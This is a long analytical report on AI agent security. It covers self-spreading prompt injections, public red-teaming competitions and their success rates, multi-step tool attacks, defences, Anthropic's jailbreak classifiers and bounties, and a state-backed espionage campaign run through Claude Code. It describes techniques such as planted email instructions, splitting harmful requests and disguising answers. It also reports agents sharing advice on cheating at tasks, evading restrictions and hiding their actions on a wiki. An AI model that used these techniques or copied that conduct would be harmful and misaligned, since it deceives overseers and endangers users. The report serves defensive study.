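None of the incidents reported up to September 2026 amounted to a malicious outbreak. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for one on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. They found several attempts to start self-spreading instructions but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their own method for spreading instructions also failed on a local imitation of the site, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. The instructions spread moderately, on one model, only when ordinary malicious software did part of the copying.

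OpenAI found self-spreading instructions during its own training, which uses an automated red-teamer called GPT-Red. The company trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. In June 2026, it gave this kind of attacker the extra goal of making a model repeat the attack where others could read it, according to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) from the Chinese outlet CBINEWS. The resulting attacks copied themselves through simulated emails, files and workplace messages. OpenAI reported no sign of them in real incidents and plans to train future models to resist them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) adds that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write files or send messages.

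Researchers have also demonstrated this spread in commercial products. The security company Radware showed that a planted instruction could spread through ChatGPT's access to a user's email, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Håkon Måløy showed that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Word, could copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, which then infected others. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, but two attempted repairs failed, and the flaw was still open when Måløy published his findings after 144 days.

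Public release makes harmful instructions harder to contain because users decide which mailboxes to connect and which documents to share, and each one gives an instruction another way to spread. Fixing Copilot would protect its users from then on, but the infected documents would remain on their computers, where another company's assistant might read them.

Harmful advice has passed between agents on the open internet without an outside attacker. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits that AI agents made to a small German wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents used the site to exchange advice on cheating at their tasks, evading the company's restrictions and hiding what they had done. Unlike in Agent Smith, nobody had planted a self-copying instruction, but the wiki gave the agents a shared memory outside OpenAI's control.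 When administrators started deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups. One agent noticed that the deletions were alphabetical and directed the others to a page whose name began with ZZZ.

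## Agents with tools in a public attack competition

An attacker has to get a harmful instruction into one agent before it can spread to others, and the agent's tools give him ways to do this. In spring 2025, Gray Swan held a public competition to test how well agents with tools resist attack. Andy Zou and others at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute reported the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

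### How a tool enlarges the attack surface

Suppose a dental practice connects the chatbot on its website to its mailbox. An attacker no longer has to use the chat, because anyone who knows the practice's address can email text to the model. The model can also send messages, so its mistakes have effects outside the chat. It uses the practice's own login, which gives it access to every patient's correspondence even when the task concerns only one patient.

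Each added tool gives the model more to read, more it can do, or both, and usually brings its own permissions. Text from any source may trigger any action, so an agent with three sources of outside text and four kinds of action has 12 possible routes from text to action, and a fourth source would add four more. A developer who tested each tool separately would miss most of these combinations.

### Instructions from a third party

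In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in material that an agent will read. The attack can succeed because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text. The model has to infer from that text which parts it should obey and which it should only read.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

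A jailbreaker has to get past the model's refusals, but an attacker using prompt injection can request an ordinary action that the user might also request, such as marking an email as read. The harm comes from the agent following the attacker's wishes instead of the user's, so refusal training may not help against these injections.

The attacker also doesn't need an account with the provider. The logs show an innocent customer making a normal request, and that customer may never find out about the attack. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only the agent's final answer, which may not mention the harmful action. Most products also show the tool calls, but the list is usually too long for anyone to check.

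Text planted on a web page can reach many people at once through their agents. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 0.5% of them, it has 500 victims. In practice, results would probably vary more from page to page, because agents running on the same model tend to respond alike to the same text. One page might work on hardly any of them and another on nearly all.

### The competition and its results

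The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they were attacking. Some of the models were not yet public.

Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, a set of simulated tools and some rules. In one, an agent working as a medical clerk had access to the records of 100 patients but was allowed to open only those of the current user. In another, attackers tried to make a calendar assistant delete all of a user's events for the year. Some scenarios called for direct attacks through the chat, which amount to jailbreaks, and others for indirect prompt injection.

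Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. Every model eventually failed on every behaviour the attackers targeted. The table gives average success rates.

| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | No figure |
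| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect injections succeeded about three times as often as direct attacks at producing prohibited content, but nearly nine times as often at causing prohibited actions. This fits the idea that refusal training works better on harmful requests than on ordinary requests from the wrong person. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the two kinds of attack involved partly different tasks.

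The paper's overall average is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%, so the two figures must measure different things. The 12.7% is probably a share of the attacks submitted for judging, not of all attempts. In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it, and successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

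Some of the successes were also doubtful. One agent's rules forbade it to speak French, and a participant passed the automated check by getting it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. Human judges at the UK AI Security Institute considered appeals from participants whose attacks the software had rejected, but participants had no reason to appeal when it wrongly accepted their attacks.

### How many tries an attack takes

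A rate of 3.4% means one success in about 29 attempts. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a similar figure of one violation every 25 chats. Both averages mix experts with beginners and easy scenarios with hard ones.

An attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked needs far fewer tries. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour broke the models on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, the share approached 100% for most models. These figures are probably a better guide to what a company faces after public release, when attackers can share their discoveries, although the developer can also fix the flaws during that time.

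Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over from one model to another. Attacks that beat the most resistant models were the most likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to fail in the same ways. A company that keeps an older model from the same developer as a backup may therefore gain little security from it. One reusable attack succeeded on 45% to 58% of the behaviours against three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% against models from Cohere and Meta.

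Larger and newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly more resistant to attack. More capable models tended to be somewhat more resistant, but there were so many exceptions that capability was a poor guide to any particular model, and release date was no better. Anthropic's Claude models held up best, even the small and fairly old Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The article gives a range of 1.5% to 6.7% across the models.

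Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. In Cisco's later tests, turning reasoning on halved the share of conversations that jailbroke Grok 4.1 Fast. Reasoning may help more with spotting a harmful aim than with working out who is giving the orders, but this is only a guess, because the models and tests also differed in other ways.

### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

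Checking each tool call separately may not be enough, because a series of permitted calls can together produce an unacceptable result. Suppose an assistant manages the lifeguards' rota at a public swimming pool. It is allowed to approve a day off if the lifeguard has leave remaining and has given a week's notice. The only three lifeguards due to work on Saturday each ask for the day off. Every request meets the conditions, so the assistant approves them all, and the pool opens on Saturday without a lifeguard.

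A check that the rota has a lifeguard on duty whenever the pool is open would have stopped the last approval. It wouldn't need to guess anyone's intentions, and it would work just as well if the requests came from three accounts on different days. When an attacker splits up a set of questions, he combines the answers where the provider can't see them, but the effects of these tool calls accumulate in a system the pool's operator controls. The operator loses that advantage if the calls send information outside, where someone else can combine it.

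In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks in which a user leads an agent through two to six tool calls and only the last is harmful. They tested the attacks on eight models. On average, 91.2% of the attacks succeeded within three tries at the final step. The rate was above 90% for seven of the models and 77.8% for the eighth, Magistral-Small, which sometimes wasn't capable enough to finish the task.

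The researchers wrote the earlier steps into the conversation's history, so they never had to persuade the agents to carry them out. The attacker also knew which tools and data the agent had. Li and colleagues ran a more realistic test on GPT-4.1 with working file and browser tools, in which the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions. The attack succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks without a prepared chain. The test had only 32 tasks, so the 35.5% could be off by about 17 percentage points either way.

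The chain also mattered less than the headline rate suggests. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single message asking for the same result. The 22-point difference includes the benefit of extra tries at the last step. Many of these agents would have taken the harmful action without any preparation, which is an argument for restricting the action itself as well as watching the steps that lead to it.

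### Defences that act on actions

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) followed planted instructions through successive stages of an agent's work. It found that the text reached every model, but what happened afterwards differed between models. A company that can't keep hostile text away from its agent can still limit what the agent does in response.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. The dental assistant could book appointments through a calendar without access to patients' files. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a review of incidents from the third quarter of 2026 recommended narrowly limited credentials, network isolation and control over who can publish software. In one incident, a Claude agent under test published a malicious software package. A security company's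 scanner installed the package, which exposed credentials that the agent then used to enter the company's systems, and narrower credentials would have given it less access.

That recommendation rests on incidents, not on a trial that changed only an agent's permissions. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, give a rough idea of how much the setting can matter. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without added safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The restricted setting was associated with a far larger drop in successful attacks than the safeguards were, but the two settings differed in much more than permissions.

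Least privilege stops an agent from doing some useful work. An AI dental assistant without access to patients' files can't tell a patient when she had her last filling. Someone also has to decide which permissions each task needs and update them as the work changes, and a busy company may find it easier to grant every permission.

**Separating trusted from untrusted text** addresses the cause of indirect prompt injection more directly. The software marks outside material so the model can tell it apart from instructions it should follow. In the *STAC* tests, one marking method reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 after three tries only from 93.4% to 92.5%. The tests were unfavourable to this method because the harmful instructions came from the user, whom the agent is meant to obey, and marking outside text can't help against those.

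Even against injections, the marks help only if the model acts on them. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences that had a reported attack success rate of 0%. Strict separation would also interfere with legitimate work. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a list her manager emailed, the agent has to follow instructions from an email.

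**Confirmation of irreversible steps** requires a person to approve an action such as a payment or a deletion before the agent takes it. An agent that asks for approval 200 times a day, at ten seconds each, takes up more than half an hour of someone's time, and people who approve nearly everything soon stop reading the requests. Asking only about steps that no one can undo would preserve more of their attention. The approval screen should also show the actual tool call, because a manipulated agent may describe it misleadingly.

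In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a setting called Auto Mode replaces frequent approvals with an automatic check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Auto Mode has been the default since mid-August. An outside firm that Anthropic commissioned ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this system, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

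Both results can be right, because Rehberger's attack was different from the ones the firm tried. If the firm's 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate of attacks like the firm's below about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are close to repeats, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Neither result shows how many attacks a person reading the old approval requests would have stopped.

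**Checks on the whole sequence** look at where a series of tool calls is heading. Li and colleagues tested several such checks, written as added instructions to the agent. The table shows how often their attacks still succeeded on GPT-4.1.

| Added instructions | First try at the final step | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to achieve | 79.3% | 87.0% |
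| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Apply lessons from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The researchers' own proposed defence, weighing harms and benefits, cut the attack success rate by almost 29 percentage points when the attacker had one try, but by only about seven when the attacker had three. On three other models, between 70% and 78% of attacks succeeded on the first try with this defence. The defence based on lessons from earlier attacks lost less of its effect over repeated tries, but those lessons came from attacks on the same simulated systems, and a company setting up a new agent wouldn't have them yet.

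Giving the attacker the exact wording of a defensive instruction lowered its success rate by seven to ten percentage points. The attacker began to argue openly against the instruction, which gave the agent more reason to refuse. Companies therefore gain little by keeping such instructions secret, at least against an automated attacker like this one.

These checks all relied on the agent under attack to notice the problem. Li and colleagues did not test separate software that compares the state of a system before and after each call, as the lifeguard check does. They also tested the agents only on attacks, so their results don't show how often an agent with these instructions would refuse legitimate work. Reasoning about the whole history before every call would also make the agent slower and more expensive to run.

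### Later competitions and the December tracker

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on Gray Swan's follow-up competition, which tested only indirect prompt injection. To succeed, an attack generally had to work and also hide its effects from the user. In three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

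These rates are much lower than the 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025, but the requirement to hide the attack and the different counting methods make it impossible to tell how much the models had improved. The conditions also favoured attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing their text, while an outsider planting text on a web page would know much less. However, successes continued at a steady rate until the end, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

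A low attack success rate in an open competition can also hide a weakness to the best attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, about nine times the rate in the competition. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios evidently resisted no matter how often the attacker tried, but a company whose own case is among the others is still vulnerable.

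Developers' own test results are hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent in about 31% of attempts before safeguards took effect, in a test with 129 browser environments and an adaptive attacker. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to injection but gave no figure. These disclosures don't show which product is weaker, though a buyer might assume it is Anthropic's because of the published figure.

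Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, applies the same tests to models from many developers. It has 17 benchmarks, reports on 78 models, and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, its figure for indirect prompt injection is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks will compromise a model. The lowest figures iAfrica reports are 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with the Claude models slightly higher. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (64.7%) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%).

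If the 15 attacks were independent, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 17% of the time against Nemotron. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, which matters most to companies that run an open-weight model themselves.

The small differences at the top are less informative. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan has since introduced version 2.0 of its benchmark, so the July and December figures may not be comparable, and Argon's 2.3% doesn't establish whether it resists attacks better or worse than Opus 5 did.

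Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI developers and sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The company developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia and still published the result that ranked Nvidia's model last.

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company relaunched its contest for agents in October with $300,000 in prizes. In a challenge in the second half of November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them, compared with 3.4% in 2025. The attackers, tasks and models had all changed, so the similar averages don't prove that security hasn't changed. Success rates varied more between models than in 2025, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5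 Super VL. About three quarters of the participants never broke any model.

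## What public testing showed about Anthropic's classifiers

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a pair of classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical weapons. It had already tested the design with invited red-teamers and thousands of software-generated attacks. The public found a universal jailbreak that neither test had found.

### Training on invented conversations

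A classifier learns from examples, but few people ask chatbots for help with nerve gas, and a developer can't wait for enough real requests to train on. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead generated examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it lists high-school chemistry as permitted and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds.

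The researchers created more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless conversations so that the classifiers would learn what to allow. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate a new set of examples.

One classifier checked the user's messages. The other scored Claude's answer as Claude wrote it and could cut it off partway, so users didn't have to wait for a check on the finished text. But the training data covered only disguises the researchers and their models had produced, so Anthropic recruited people to look for others.

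### The closed bounty

Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. They knew how the system worked, and could earn up to $15,000 for finding one technique that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An AI grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high. For most of the programme, participants could try once more after learning which answers had passed.

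Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, although it could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

The classifiers in this test also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks nearly half of all requests will stop many attacks for that reason alone. The bounty showed that a very strong defence was possible, but with a refusal rate that no company would accept.

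Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points by including a lot of material. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single jailbreak covering every question, because one that worked on only some of them would still reveal a worrying gap. The results support him, since an attacker who needed only the easiest answer could have got it with the methods in more than 30 reports, while only four reports answered the hardest question.

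Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Someone who needed such answers for ten independent steps, with a 60% chance at each, would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But that person could also look up the missing steps elsewhere.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then retrained the classifiers on smaller models, with a longer list of permitted content, and tested them on 10,000 generated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of these worked on Claude alone and 4.4% on Claude with the classifiers. No single disguise in the test got answers to all ten of its questions, which the researchers took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. They also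 raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This version covered only chemical weapons. A version built the same way for the full range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and posed eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic introduced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out everyone who failed it.

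Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of Anthropic's challenge, but four participants did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal one, which needed changes for some questions and part of the answer to the last one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The prize may have contributed to their success, but they had also had more time to experiment by then.

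The public succeeded in fewer hours than the invited red-teamers had spent without success, but this doesn't show that they were better attackers. They faced classifiers that blocked far less, got quicker feedback from the automatic grader, and had to answer eight questions instead of ten, all in one field. It is fairer to compare their results with those of the generated attacks, which had been run against a similarly permissive system. Those attacks had not revealed that a universal jailbreak was possible, but people found one within a week.

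Anthropic argues that attacking was easier in the demonstration than it would be in practice. A criminal has no grader and can check an answer only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have updated them and investigated anyone who kept setting them off. The participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, which would have been hard to miss from a single account but easier to miss if spread across 50 accounts that Anthropic couldn't link.

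### The redesign of January 2026

Anthropic kept paying people to attack the classifiers, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on an updated version guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported four attacks on that model's classifiers that got it to answer every question in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Finding one took 27 hours on average.

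The attacks exploited two kinds of weakness. Some split the harmful request into pieces scattered through a long, ordinary-looking text, so the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others got the model to answer in a disguised form that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing what the user had asked. Similarly, someone who overhears a couple say "the dentist is at seven" won't suspect a surprise party unless they also heard the couple agree to call it "the dentist".

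Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. This also helps against requests split into pieces, because the model often has to reassemble them as it starts to answer. But the first exchange classifier used a larger model to check the answers, which made the safeguard about 50% more expensive to run.

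The final design reduces computation by using a probe, a simple formula that turns signals inside Claude into a suspicion score. Claude already computes those signals to write its answer, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. More false alarms are acceptable from the probe because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with the separate classifier's than the mistakes of two separate classifiers overlapped with each other.

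The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
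| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

The gain in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000, and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it had been no better than the old design, they would have found about four on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Across the three newer designs, testers found a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but the underlying models, half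 of the questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% fall from the 0.38% in the first paper. The old design in the table refused only 0.073%, and measured against that, the fall is about 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. On a service with ten million requests a day, 0.05% is 5,000 refusals. These probably fall mostly on people with scientific questions, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If only 1% of traffic concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell there, one such request in 20 would be refused. Anthropic faced the same trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests when it set the safety margin for Claude Fable 5.

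Disguising a request can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such jailbreaks on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but that may change. Bounty participants had found none for the two-classifier sequence either, yet experts working outside the bounty found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

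### How well public attackers represent real ones

Public attackers' prompts are more varied than any laboratory's test set and tend to be more elaborate. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counted the tactics in jailbreaks from two large collections of real chats, whose users had not been told to attack anything. The prompts combined about six tactics on average, compared with four or five in prompts from three automated methods and about two in public data for safety training. Part of that gap arises because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on a lightly protected model. This selection may also explain why other researchers, who looked at real jailbreak attempts in general, found them no more complex than ordinary conversations.

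People with something to gain also adapt to the system they are attacking. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found that 71% of the jailbreaks they collected rarely worked after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023. But when they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Testing only the original prompts would have made the update look much stronger than it was.

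Outsiders attack the whole product, including the software around the model. One report in the closed bounty looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had caught the harmful answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, reach the user after the classifier flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have counted this as a successful defence.

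People who enter a contest aren't a representative sample of criminals. They want the prize, so some focused on the grader. Anthropic paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to look for anything better. A weapon maker needs correct instructions and may be willing to work for months. Scale AI's set of human jailbreaks has a similar limitation because it records what skilled people did for pay.

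The most successful attackers may also keep their methods secret. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can claim a bounty once, or keep using or selling it until it stops working. Outside firms working for Anthropic search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, but they can find only the ones that people share or advertise.

A developer's own records have another bias, because staff mostly examine what a monitor has flagged. Suppose attackers use two techniques 1,000 times each, and the monitor catches 80% of the first and 5% of the second. The records then contain 800 attacks of the first kind and 50 of the second. The second technique makes up half of all attacks but only 6% of those on record. A developer who trained on those records would improve the defence mainly where it was already strong.

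The overlap between two sources can give a rough idea of how many techniques both have missed. If a bounty finds 20 techniques and monitoring finds 30, with five in both, monitoring has found a quarter of the bounty's techniques. If it has also found a quarter of all techniques, there are about 120. The real total is probably higher, because both sources tend to find the same conspicuous attacks.

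### Collections of jailbreaks from real use

Researchers outside the large AI companies rarely see private logs, so they have relied on what users publish. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public data sets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from labels that users had attached. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, nearly four fifths of which shared only one. The users of 28 accounts kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

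That study shows how jailbreaks spread in public, but it couldn't include those that people kept private. *WildTeaming at Scale* came closer to private use by starting from chat logs, and it sorted the tactics it found into about 5,700 groups. However, it used only single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, so it left out attacks the tool missed, Crescendo-style conversations, and tasks split between sessions.

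Both collections are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe attacks on models that have long since been replaced. A later collection, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), arranges 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests by date to show how quickly a detector becomes outdated. A detector trained on the first month and left unchanged missed a growing share of jailbreaks, rising from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

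The study appeared in 2025, but its data end in December 2023 and come partly from Shen and colleagues' collection. For another part of the data, the researchers used each jailbreak's votes on a sharing website to estimate how often people used it, because privacy rules kept them from getting the real traffic they would have preferred. They also excluded multi-turn attacks and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, so the decline could well be faster in practice.

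Larger collections don't necessarily solve this problem. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but it draws on data sets from earlier research, many of them built to test particular attack methods. It can therefore include thousands of program-generated prompts for a technique that hardly anyone has used.

### Rapid response

If new jailbreaks will keep appearing, a developer can try to block each one soon after its first use. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from very few examples. For each of six known strategies, including Crescendo, they took one successful attack and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful goals. They trained an input classifier on the imitations and a similar number of harmless requests, and set its threshold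 so that it would refuse about as many requests as before.

The update cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the filter had never seen. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% when the filter trained without them, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

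The smaller gain on altered versions is probably closer to what a developer would see, since attackers change their methods once they stop working. Even that test was fairly easy, because every altered attack came from a strategy the filter had already seen. The result therefore doesn't show how the filter would handle a new strategy. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) gives some indication of how a filter performs without such preparation. A widely used one caught only 50%, 20% and 12% of three unfamiliar kinds of disguised request.

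Piet and colleagues found a similar limit when they automated the process. Each week their detector labelled the latest requests and retrained on its own labels, with no help from people after the first month. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without retraining, while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. The detector could label a completely new attack harmless, and retraining would then teach it to let that attack through.

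Their remedy was a second monitor that extracts the apparent jailbreak technique from a suspicious prompt, applies it to questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This caught some new attacks that the retrained detector missed. But it wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless requests, so it is better suited to alerting staff than to blocking users automatically.

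Speed matters as much as accuracy. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, so the first attacker gets what he asked for. Like offline monitoring, this approach protects mainly against harm that takes many answers. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the updates work may design jailbreaks to evade them.

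By 2026 developers had begun to automate the whole cycle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier on a live service, where AI agents look for new jailbreaks and for kinds of harm the classifier doesn't yet cover. Each confirmed failure triggers an update, and the classifier has been updated six times. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead searches for newly published research and data sets, using their popularity as a rough guide to quality. It can find an attack before anyone tries it on the service, but only after someone has published it. The live system doesn't depend on publication, but it has to detect that an attack succeeded. Neither system will patch a jailbreak that its inventor keeps private and that leaves nothing suspicious in the traffic.

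## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. SC Media puts the success rate at 10% to 17%, or three to five intrusions. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, reported 30 breaches.

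### How the parts worked together

The group got past Claude's safeguards by combining methods that researchers had mostly studied separately. The operators posed as security staff carrying out authorised tests. Their software split each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked legitimate by themselves and gave them to several Claude agents. The agents mainly used free, everyday security-testing tools, which the group connected to Claude through an open standard for linking models to other software.

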